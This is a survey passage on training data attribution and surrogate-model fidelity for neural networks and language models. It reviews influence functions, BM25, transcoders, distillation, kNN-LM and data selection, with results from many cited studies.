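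Removing all this text lowered accuracy surprisingly little, from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia and from 18.8% to 15.1% for the 5.6-billion-token model. Of the 3,221 facts in the Wikipedia test, the full model alone answered 261 correctly and the filtered model alone answered 158. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the 158 to interference between facts, since removing a name can also remove a wrong answer that competed with the right one. But each model was trained only once, with its own random order of examples, so chance may have contributed to both numbers. The full model may have got some of the 261 right for reasons other than the removed sentences.

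For these facts, at most 26% of the top ten sentences contained both names for the Wikipedia model, and at most 35% for the other. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences contained only one of the names. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to unit length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

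A sentence with only one name doesn't contain the answer, but it may still have changed the model. Frequent mentions of Buenos Aires could make it a likely answer to questions about capitals in general. These low percentages therefore show that the methods often fail to find texts that state a fact, but not how often they miss influential texts.

BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts, again partly because of the subtraction. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels the contribution of "Paris", so any sentence about France can rank highly. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

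This helps to explain why other studies favoured BM25. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues found BM25 better than TrackStar at retrieving texts that support a fact. They also cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the answer among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

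These two results are consistent, but the studies measured different things. Chang and colleagues compared two ways of finding the same texts, while Ruis and colleagues checked whether one method's list included the answer. Ruis and colleagues also searched only a sample of the training data, which may have left out some supporting documents. Neither result shows that the model learned the fact from the texts that BM25 ranks highest.

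### When the evidence is a few words long

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this doubt by training on invented facts. They fine-tuned a language model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returned the same value. The functions' names were new tokens, so the model could have learned the values only from these documents. Another task used made-up rules for sorting objects into queues.

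TRAK and EK-FAC found a smaller share of the supporting documents when more documents stated each fact. With one document per function, TRAK found about 90% of them and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. Adding documents that copied the query's wording but described other functions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names.

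Some of the decline with more documents may not be an error. If 50 documents teach the same fact, each may have a leave-one-out effect close to zero, as with the duplicate photographs. The retrieval test would count an accurate estimate of that effect as a failure. But redundancy can't explain why documents about other functions ranked higher.

Yu and colleagues found that the methods gave too little weight to the few tokens that stated the fact. A document's score normally averages over all its tokens, most of which are irrelevant to the query. The usual loss for a token, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives it, makes this worse. Its gradient equals

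(1 − p) × the gradient of −log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose the token that states the answer now has probability 0.99 and an irrelevant token has probability 0.2. The factor 1 − p is 0.01 for the answer and 0.8 for the irrelevant token, so the irrelevant token gets 80 times as much weight. Yu and colleagues remove this factor by using −log(p/(1 − p)) as the loss when they compute attribution scores. This makes some sense, because a token that the model now predicts confidently may have changed the parameters a lot when the model did not yet expect it.

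They also tried averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per function and misleading documents added, the plain dot product of gradients found 1% of the supporting documents. The new loss alone raised this to 35%, averaging the top ten tokens alone raised it to 30%, and the two changes together raised it to 100%.

The new loss also helped to find texts whose removal reduced accuracy. For an existing set of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. At the largest number of removals, the new loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Choosing the top ten tokens made little difference here, so the best way to combine token scores probably depends on how the evidence is spread through a document.

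### Do different methods agree?

If two methods produced nearly the same ranking, we could use the one that needs less computation. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal activations, external text embeddings and shared words, respectively. They fine-tuned seven language models on five tasks each and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each pairing of model and task.

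Methods from different families agreed little. For example, gradient and embedding rankings were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth inspected some of the closest matches and found that BM25 often grouped documents because they shared a prompt template. Gradients and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, perhaps because neither kind of answer provides the requested help. So these methods can disagree because they measure different kinds of similarity.

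Schoenegger and Roth also checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Gradient similarity predicted well which document influence functions would rank higher, even though the average correlation between the two methods' rankings was negligible. They conclude that methods can agree about pairs of documents while disagreeing about the full ranking.

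That conclusion needs care, because a full ranking is made up of pairs. For each query, the test fits a single weight to the difference between two documents' scores, and a negative weight reverses the predicted order. Suppose two methods rank the documents identically for one query and in reverse order for another. Their average correlation is 0, but the test can still predict every pair by using a negative weight for the second query. High accuracy with no average correlation therefore suggests that the rankings matched for some queries and were reversed for others. For the reversed queries, someone who used one method in place of the other could mistake the most harmful examples for the most helpful ones.

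Agreement between two methods also doesn't show that either is faithful to the model, since similar methods can make the same mistake. Schoenegger and Roth didn't compare the rankings with the results of retraining.

### Deleting, repeating or rewriting the examples

If attribution scores are right, changing the highest-ranked examples should change the model more than changing random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this with four language models of one to seven billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen or weaken the models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions. One example expected to strengthen it was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with an answer explaining that she is fictional.

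The researchers took 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples from each end of the ranking. They retrained each model after deleting these examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their answers, keeping the order of the data fixed. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers to encourage or discourage declining had much larger effects in the intended direction, which also exceeded the effects of rewriting random examples.

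For one model, the experiment was repeated with refusals of unsafe requests. The table shows the model's scores on a benchmark of harmful prompts, where higher is safer. The unmodified model scored 0.792.

| Change | Supposedly helpful examples | Supposedly harmful examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
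| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the helpful examples gave the same result as deleting the harmful ones, although the first should have lowered the score and the second should have raised it. These examples therefore don't seem to account for much of the model's behaviour, at least in groups of this size. Other fine-tuning examples, or the model's earlier training, may have been enough to produce it.

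Luo and colleagues argue that influence functions still find good training examples to intervene on. The rewriting results support this, although on this benchmark, rewriting random examples to discourage refusal worked almost as well as rewriting the helpful ones. But a rewritten answer has a different gradient, so its effect on the model doesn't show what effect the original answer had. Many of the selected prompts also involved unanswerable questions, and new answers to such prompts could easily affect how the model responds to similar queries.

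Rewriting also had a drawback. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the helpful examples to encourage refusal, the score on a test for needless refusals of harmless requests worsened from 0.516 to 0.252.

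## Does the surrogate work the way the network does?

A surrogate can give almost the same answers as a network without computing them the same way. The tests in the previous section mostly changed the training data to see whether particular examples mattered. To test a surrogate, we leave the network as it is, give both models the same inputs and compare what they do. The result depends on which inputs we choose and how we measure the match.

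### Measuring the match

Label agreement is the share of inputs for which the surrogate and the network choose the same label. Craven and Shavlik used it to judge TREPAN's trees. The measure ignores how confident either model was, and a high value can be easy to get. If a network approves 90% of loan applications, a surrogate that approves every application agrees with it 90% of the time.

For numerical outputs, a common measure is

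R² = 1 − (average squared difference between the two models' outputs) / (variance of the network's outputs).

R² depends on the size of the outputs as well as their order. If the network's outputs average zero and the surrogate's outputs are always half as large, R² is 0.75. A rank correlation, such as the Kendall's τ that Engel and colleagues used for kernel surrogates, is 1 in this case, because both models put the inputs in the same order.

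KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two models give each label. If the network gives label c the probability p_c and the surrogate gives it q_c, the divergence is the sum of p_c·log(p_c/q_c) over all labels. It is zero only when the probabilities are identical. Suppose the network gives "approve" a probability of 0.6. A surrogate that gives it 0.9 predicts the same label, with a KL divergence of 0.31. A surrogate that gives it 0.45 predicts the other label, but its divergence is only 0.05. The first surrogate therefore scores better on label agreement but worse on KL divergence.

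All of these measures compare outputs on the inputs we already have. To measure agreement under intervention, we make the same change to both models or their inputs and compare how their outputs change. Suppose that in a lender's records, everyone in one postcode has a high income and everyone in another has a low one. If the network uses only income and the surrogate uses only postcode, they could give identical outputs for every record. But if we change only the postcode on an application, the surrogate's decision changes and the network's doesn't.

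In real records, a few applicants' incomes don't match their postcodes. The comparison might then look like this:

| Applications | Number | Same decision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 9,310 | 95% |
| Income doesn't match postcode | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,350 | 93.5% |

The models disagree on four out of five of the rare applications, but this lowers their overall agreement by only 1.5 percentage points. The people who submitted them may also be the applicants who most want an explanation.

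### A good copy of the network can be a poor model of the data

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network and a linear model on the same data, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. For medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92. But when predicting the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the linear model trained on the data had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67.

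The linear surrogate could not capture the network's advantage over the best linear model. No linear model can beat that one on the data used for fitting, so the advantage had to come from the nonlinear part of the network's behaviour, which a linear surrogate leaves out. A surrogate can therefore account for 92% of the variation in a network's outputs and still omit the part that makes the network better than a linear model.

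The fall to 0.67 is harder to explain. If both linear models were exact best fits and all the scores came from the same data, most of the network's squared error would follow a linear pattern. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98, which seems too high for a model of insurance costs. The exact figure of 0.67 may therefore be partly due to how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models.

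These results limit what we can learn about the data from a surrogate, but it can still be a good description of the network. If the surrogate gives age a large weight, that is evidence that the network's predictions rise with age, which would interest someone auditing the network. It is weaker evidence that actual costs rise at that rate, because the surrogate copies the network's mistakes. Someone studying costs would do better to fit a linear model directly to the cost data.

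Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only homes from the middle 80% of the income distribution, and tested it on homes from the lowest and highest tenths too. The errors in this table are typical differences between predicted and actual prices.

| Homes | Surrogate's R² with the network | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | About 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
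| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | About 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

For the highest incomes, the surrogate matched the network as closely as before, but it now predicted prices better than the network did because the network had become much less accurate. We couldn't see this from the fidelity score, which doesn't use the actual prices.

Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity at the bottom to highly nonlinear behaviour there. That may be right, but R² also falls when the network's outputs vary less. An average squared difference of 0.1 gives an R² of 0.9 if the variance is 1, and 0.5 if the variance is 0.2. Reporting the size of the difference alongside R² would help when comparing groups of inputs.

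### Simplified copies on unfamiliar inputs

We might expect a surrogate to match the network more closely if it kept most of the network and simplified only one part. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small language models trained on strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, and those in training were at most ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

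The model's second layer does this with attention. It compares a vector for the current token, called a query, with vectors for the earlier tokens, called keys, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match the query best. The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and kept only the few directions in which they varied most. This is a common way to make a network's activations simple enough to plot.

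Even when reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. The two models differed considerably on unfamiliar patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. A researcher who had compared them only on familiar patterns would have underestimated what the original could do.

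Another simplification, which forced the second layer to attend only to the single best match, made the opposite error. This copy was faithful to the network on every test except strings nested more deeply than any in training. The network was right about 75% of the time on these strings, and the copy was right slightly more often, so as an explanation it leaves out some of the network's mistakes.

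Friedman and colleagues think the reduced vectors keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer details that the network needs for unfamiliar strings. Adding unusual strings to the data used for the simplification might help. But some important details may still account for little of the variation, so a method that keeps the directions of greatest variation can discard them.

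Similar gaps appeared in larger models that predicted the next character in computer code. The models had trained only on Java, and the simplified copies matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement was worst when the task was to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying a single attention unit cut it to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. Agreement did not noticeably fall on Java with deeper nesting, so we can't assume that every change in the inputs lowers it. These models were still small, and each test simplified only one part. Simplifying several at once might cause larger gaps.

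### Students that could match their teachers but don't

A linear surrogate or a reduced copy may be unable to do everything the network does. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) avoided this limitation by distilling teacher networks into students with the same architecture. Such a student could match its teacher exactly if training gave it the same parameters.

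With enough extra training images, a student network trained to copy a small classifier of handwritten digits chose the same label as its teacher for over 99% of test images. For a larger teacher trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added artificial images to the student's training data. When the teacher averaged the probabilities of five networks, the best method they tried reached 86% agreement.

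Even 86% may overstate how much the student learned from its teacher. If two unrelated networks are right 75% and 95% of the time, they must both be right, and so agree, on at least 70% of the inputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students to imitate an independent teacher, and found that these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did. Most tests of surrogates lack this control, though it would be easy to add one for a decision tree by fitting a second tree to another network trained on the same task.

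The main problem seemed to be that training from a random start didn't find a student that matched the teacher, even though one existed. In a simpler experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000. The researchers then set the student's starting parameters partway between random values and the teacher's. Starting a quarter of the way to the teacher's didn't solve the problem, but starting three eighths of the way produced nearly 100% agreement.

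We can't start training a decision tree from parameters partway towards a network's, because the two have different parameters. TREPAN grows its trees without gradient descent, so the training problem may not apply to it. But soft decision trees and transcoders use gradient descent, so a poor match to the network might come from their training rather than their simplicity.

A student that matches its teacher less closely can perform better. When a CIFAR-100 student had the same design as its single teacher, more training images brought it closer to the teacher but lowered its test accuracy. Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that on small datasets, students that matched their teachers more closely gained more accuracy, although none matched perfectly. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared the text of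 language models' answers and found only a weak correlation between a student's similarity to its teacher and its performance. We therefore can't infer a surrogate's fidelity from its accuracy.

### Agreeing on the answer but not on the evidence

Companies often sell access to a language model without letting users inspect its parameters. A researcher may then study an open model and hope that the findings also apply to the closed one. The open model serves as a surrogate, even though it isn't necessarily simpler than the closed model and nobody fitted it to the closed model's outputs.

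In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage. For each question, they recorded the model's log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". They defined prediction fidelity as the squared correlation between two models' log-odds.

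They then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how the log-odds changed. If both models rely on the same sentence, removing it should affect both. The squared correlation between these changes was their attribution fidelity. (These attributions score parts of the prompt, not training examples.)

Over all pairs of models, the median agreement was 0.718 for predictions, 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences, and 0.168 for the effects of removing single words. Random variation between measurements doesn't explain the lower agreement on sentences, because repeating the measurements gave a squared correlation of at least 0.913.

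Prediction fidelity looks high partly because good models tend to favor the same correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest. Two models both give "yes" average log-odds of 2 on the first half and −2 on the second, and each model's log-odds vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. Their squared correlation across all questions is 0.64, even though the models share only a tendency to favor the correct answer. The same effect appeared with Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's closed models. Their squared correlation was 0.66 overall, but only 0.42 for questions with one answer and 0.35 for questions with the other.

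The table gives the median squared correlations for different groups of questions.

| Questions | Predictions | Effects of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "Yes", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "No", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap almost disappears when we separate the questions by answer, and it reverses on the questions both models got right. Keeping only those questions also narrows the range of the models' log-odds, which can lower a correlation. The results still show that agreement on answers isn't enough to establish agreement on evidence, so we have to measure both, but they don't show that models generally agree more about answers than about evidence.

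Looking inside the models can also mislead us, because two models may attend to the same sentence but use it differently. Among the open models, average attention patterns were very similar, with a median squared correlation of 0.904. But one model's attention accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in how removing sentences affected another model.

The study covered questions with a fixed set of answers, and we don't know how well the results apply to longer responses. Chlenski and colleagues also had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they don't give users the probabilities needed for the tests.

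### Reconstructing a part or replacing it

We can compare a replacement model with the original network by the output of the replaced part or by the predictions of the whole model. Suppose an MLP outputs (1, 10), and only the first number affects the language model's prediction. A transcoder that outputs (0, 10) has a squared error of 1, while one that outputs (1, 5) has a squared error of 25. The second transcoder has the larger error but leaves the prediction unchanged.

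In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found this kind of difference in real language models. They compared transcoders with a simpler approximation that keeps an MLP's 50 or so most active neurons for each token and sets the rest to zero. The simpler approximation did badly at first. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, its reconstruction error was larger than if it had always output the average.

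The researchers then trained a linear correction to the approximation's output. With this correction, the language model's predictions were closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence, than with transcoders, even though the reconstruction error was still substantially higher. Further corrections reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve the predictions. The simpler approximation also gave closer predictions than transcoders in the other models tested.

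Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the language model's behaviour. But their comparison of predictions somewhat favoured the correction, which they trained partly to reduce KL divergence, over a transcoder trained only to reconstruct the MLP's output. Giving the transcoders the same extra training would make the comparison fairer.

The MLP and a transcoder also responded differently to small changes in their input. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between their responses was only about 0.3. Transcoder features that closely resembled a single neuron accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the other features alone reached about 0.05. In the later layers, keeping just the most active neurons matched the MLP's responses at least as well as the transcoder did, even without a correction.

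Many transcoder features also change from one training run to another. When the researchers trained two transcoders with about a million features each from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. Many of the features that reappeared resembled single neurons. If two transcoders break the same MLP into different features, we can't assume that either set shows the network's own parts.

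A local replacement model hides these differences on a single prompt, because its error terms force its output to match the original. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) build local replacement models of an image generator with the same kind of correction. They test an explanation by changing a feature while the generator is running and looking at the final image, which gives better evidence than the exact match. In ten of their experiments, annotators compared images with and without such a change, and didn't know which was which.

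In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) changed the language model instead of the transcoder. (This is Edward Friedman, not the Dan Friedman of the bracket experiments.) They edited the parameters of Gemma-2-2B to change its answer to one factual question, for example, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then drew attribution graphs with a cross-layer transcoder trained on the original model.

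Across 20 edits, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and barely changed on prompts about other subjects. The completeness score, a less strict measure of how much of a graph comes from error terms, fell by only about 0.06 on prompts about the edited fact. A researcher who looked only at the completeness score, or only at an average over many prompts, could have missed the problem.

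Training the transcoder further on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the replacement score. This was a weak test, because training stopped after only 100 steps, once the transcoder's general performance was as good as it had been on the original model. One edited fact has almost no effect on general performance, so there was little for the training to correct. The same problem could affect a developer who fine-tunes a network slightly and keeps using the old surrogate.

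### Should we explain the network or replace it?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on explanations like these in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. She warns that explaining an opaque model may encourage people to keep using it, and that the harm could be catastrophic. She would rather people design interpretable models from the start.

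The fidelity results support part of this argument. If a readable surrogate always agreed with the network, we could use it instead of the network. If it sometimes disagrees, its explanation must be wrong for some people. A person refused bail needs the reasons for that decision, and a surrogate that agrees with the network on 95% of defendants may be wrong about this one. With an interpretable model, the explanation is the calculation that produced the decision.

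*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case but distinguishes between high and low stakes. Choosing the wrong online advertisement matters much less than making a wrong medical diagnosis. For serious decisions, the paper recommends always trying to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the opaque one, and says that most people don't even try.

Whether such a model exists depends on the task. The decision trees and linear model described earlier were less accurate than neural networks, but this doesn't refute Rudin, because better interpretable models could be built. But a short decision tree can't replace a large language model, and in such cases Vidal and Ferry accept post-hoc explanations.

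A partial surrogate can also be good enough for a limited purpose. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence in a passage had most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of the prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a method that only counted shared words and 29% for chance. On the other two thirds, the predictions were right only 47% of the time.

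An 82% success rate would help someone decide which sentence to test first. They could remove it from GPT-4o's prompt and see whether the answer changed, so a wrong guess would require one extra test. LIME was useful for the newsgroup classifier in the same way, because it identified words worth checking. But an 82% success rate would be far too low to certify that a closed model never relies on an applicant's race.

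This reply to Rudin works best when people can test the surrogate's explanations on the real network. It is much weaker when a company presents a surrogate's explanation as the final reason for a decision and doesn't let anyone check it. People can also build models that make local surrogates produce misleading explanations, so a reassuring explanation doesn't prove that a model is safe or fair.

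### Why we can't rank these scores against scores for examples

A surrogate whose outputs have a rank correlation of 0.8 with the network's isn't necessarily as faithful as an attribution method with a linear datamodeling score of 0.8. Both scores are rank correlations, but we compute the surrogate's by varying the inputs to one network, and the attribution method's by keeping the query fixed and varying the training data, which gives us a different network each time.

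For the squaring network, the formula x² is a perfect surrogate, but it doesn't show which examples the network learned from. A perfect list of leave-one-out effects at x = 1.5 would show how removing each training example affects the network's behavior at that point, but not what the current network outputs at x = 1.6.

The tests also differ in difficulty. A surrogate has to match a fixed network, which normally gives the same output for a given input, while an attribution method has to predict the results of new training runs, which vary even when the data don't. A score of 0.5 could therefore be poor for a surrogate and close to the best possible for an attribution method. Even two surrogate scores may not be comparable. Chlenski and colleagues used squared correlations for yes-or-no questions and a different coefficient for questions with more possible answers, and they warn against comparing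 the sizes of the two measures.

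## Can these explanations save computation or make predictions?

Many of these explanations can make predictions, some about as accurately as the original network. The computation they save is limited because most of them still require running the network, and finding the training examples that matter can take longer than training on all of them.

A simpler model might save computation by replacing the network at inference, when a trained model runs on new inputs. Using attribution scores to choose training examples might also shorten training. But producing an explanation takes time too, so a method that saves computation at one stage may use more at another.

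### Predicting from a few neighbours

*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* presents EBE-DNN, which runs an image through a trained network up to a chosen layer, finds the k training images with the most similar embeddings, and predicts their most common label. Each of the k images has a weight of 1/k, so if k is 10 and seven of the images are labelled "dog", that label scores 0.7.

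The study tested EBE-DNN with ResNet-18 on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. On the digits, EBE-DNN was more accurate than the network itself whichever layer it used, except the shallowest. On the clothing, it did best with the middle layers. On CIFAR-10, it roughly matched the network when it used layer 16 or 19 of the 20, but did much worse with layer 15. The number of neighbours mattered less than the layer. Ten seemed a good compromise for CIFAR-10, so each prediction depends on ten of the 50,000 training images.

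The comparison of layers used the test images, which probably makes the best layer look slightly better than it is. The user also chooses k, so the result shows that ten neighbours are enough for an accurate classifier, not that the network itself relies on ten images.

Wrapper boxes apply the same idea to language models. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) tried three classic models on a network's embeddings: five nearest neighbours, a decision tree, and a method that sorts the training examples into two or three clusters and gives each new input the label of the closest cluster. They used 9,900 statements for detecting toxic speech and about 569,000 sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The last three columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

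| Language model | Task | Network's accuracy | Neighbours | Tree | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Toxic speech | 80.85% | +0.74 | +0.32 | −0.96 |
| DeBERTa | Toxic speech | 82.77% | +0.96 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| Flan-T5 | Toxic speech | 81.38% | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| BART | Sentence pairs | 90.28% | +0.11 | −0.92 | −2.82 |
| DeBERTa | Sentence pairs | 91.75% | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.84 |
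| Flan-T5 | Sentence pairs | 90.85% | −0.62 | +0.01 | −0.12 |

Two models with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. The tree built on DeBERTa's embeddings was almost as accurate as the network at detecting toxic speech, but it caught only 62% of the toxic statements, while the network caught 74%. Its accuracy stayed close to the network's because it raised fewer false alarms.

Five examples determine each nearest-neighbour prediction, but removing those five often doesn't change it, because the next-closest examples tend to have the same label. With DeBERTa's embeddings, Su and colleagues had to remove a median of 211 training examples to change a prediction about toxic speech. With clusters, the median was 6,377 out of 6,980. They kept the embeddings fixed, so these numbers don't show what the network would do if it were retrained without those examples.

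Neither method saves much computation at inference. A wrapper box replaces only the network's last layer, so all the earlier layers still compute the embedding. EBE-DNN could skip the later layers if it took its embedding from a middle layer, but it would then have to search the stored embeddings, and the study compared accuracy, not running time. Both methods also leave the embedding itself unexplained.

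### Neighbours in a language model

In 2019, researchers were already using neighbours to improve a language model's predictions. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced kNN-LM. They ran a trained language model over a collection of text once. For every position, they stored the embedding of the preceding text and the token that came next. To predict a new token, kNN-LM finds the stored embeddings closest to the current one. Each neighbour then votes for the token that followed it, with a weight proportional to exp(−distance). The final prediction mixes these votes with the language model's own probabilities:

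final probability = λ × neighbours' share + (1 − λ) × language model's probability.

Suppose the three closest neighbours are at distances 0, 1 and 2. "Lisbon" followed the first two and "Porto" followed the third. The neighbours' weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, so "Lisbon" gets 91% of the total weight. If the language model gave "Lisbon" a probability of 0.2 and λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.38.

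Khandelwal and colleagues let a language model search the same Wikipedia text it had trained on, which lowered its perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. In another experiment, they trained a model on 100 million tokens and let it search three billion. Its perplexity was 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all three billion, so searching stored text replaced some training.

The neighbours explain only part of a kNN-LM prediction. The best λ for the Wikipedia text was 0.25, so the 1,024 neighbours retrieved for each token together accounted for a quarter of the prediction.

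Later work found that the gains were narrower than one would expect from the perplexity. According to *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024), earlier studies had shown that kNN-LMs help with only a narrow set of tokens and become less reliable in longer texts. The models also often fail to find the statements needed for reasoning.

*Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval* (2022) points out that kNN-LM searches its stored embeddings at every token, which takes significantly longer than running the language model. Approximate search is faster, and *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found that it even gave better results on new text than exact search. But the embeddings for the 103 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment still take up nearly 500 gigabytes, even with GPT-2 small.

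### Replacing the search with a small network

*On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training* (Chiang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) later replaced the search with a small network that imitates it by mapping an embedding directly to the next token. This cut storage by a factor of more than 25.

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, ran the neighbour search once, in advance, and trained a billion-parameter network to reproduce the neighbours' votes. For five billion tokens, the network takes up 4 gigabytes, while the stored embeddings would need 40 terabytes. In their tests, a language model using this network produced the first token of an answer 5.6 times as fast as kNN-LM. Accuracy didn't seem to suffer, since it did better on question answering than a system that retrieves passages and adds them to the prompt. But the network replaces only the search,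 so the language model still has to run, and the two together take about 1.2 times as long as the language model alone.

*Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) expanded the searchable text to 207 billion tokens. A language model with 410 million parameters averaged 29.86 on 17 benchmarks. Adding a memory network with 6.9 billion parameters raised the average to 37.34, about the same as the 37.24 of a model with 12 billion parameters. Together, the language model and memory network have 39% fewer parameters than the 12-billion-parameter model, which should save computation at inference.

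This doesn't mean the pair took less computation to create. The memory network began as a fully trained language model and then trained on another 300 billion tokens, as many as in its original training. By the paper's figures, the neighbours' stored votes alone would fill about 80 terabytes.

*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) also removes the search at inference, and *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes several similar methods. These methods keep the gains from neighbours, but a reader can no longer see which passages favoured a token, because a memory network outputs probabilities without neighbours.

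### When a surrogate replaces the whole network

A surrogate can save more computation at inference if it runs without the network. A soft decision tree of depth eight, like Frosst and Hinton's, classifies a handwritten digit using eight filters of 784 weights, or about 6,300 multiplications. But their tree gets 3.2% of the digits wrong, four times as many as the network it learned from. That error rate may be acceptable for some tasks, but the saving would not justify it for reading cheques.

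Distillation also takes time. If it takes ten hours and the surrogate saves a tenth of a second per input, the surrogate must process 360,000 inputs to make up for the time spent on distillation. A search engine may handle that many in a few minutes, while a hospital clinic may need many years.

Someone who only wants a predictor that takes little compute could also try training a simple model directly on the data. This worked better than a surrogate for predicting medical costs in Eshbaugh's study, but worse for classifying digits in Frosst and Hinton's.

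Replacement models for large language models don't save computation at inference, because their transcoders are usually larger than the parts they imitate, and a local replacement model also requires running the original model.

### Choosing data for training

Attribution scores could reduce the computation needed for training if a small, well-chosen set of examples worked as well as a large one. LESS, a method from 2024, uses a few examples of a task, called queries, to select data from a large pool for fine-tuning a language model on that task. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes LESS as a version of TracIn for Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based.

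LESS first trains the language model briefly on a random sample of the pool and saves several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it computes the parameter change that Adam would make for each candidate and measures the cosine similarity between that change and each query's gradient. A candidate's score for a query is the average of these similarities over the checkpoints. LoRA and random projections reduce the number of dimensions in the vectors being compared.

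We then use the scores to select examples. The original rule ranks each candidate by its highest score for any query. Suppose one query is about algebra and the other about geometry. Candidates A and B score 0.9 and 0.8 for algebra, and C scores 0.6 for geometry. If we want two examples, this rule picks A and B, both for algebra, and none for geometry. An alternative called round-robin goes through the queries in turn and picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate for each, so it picks A and C.

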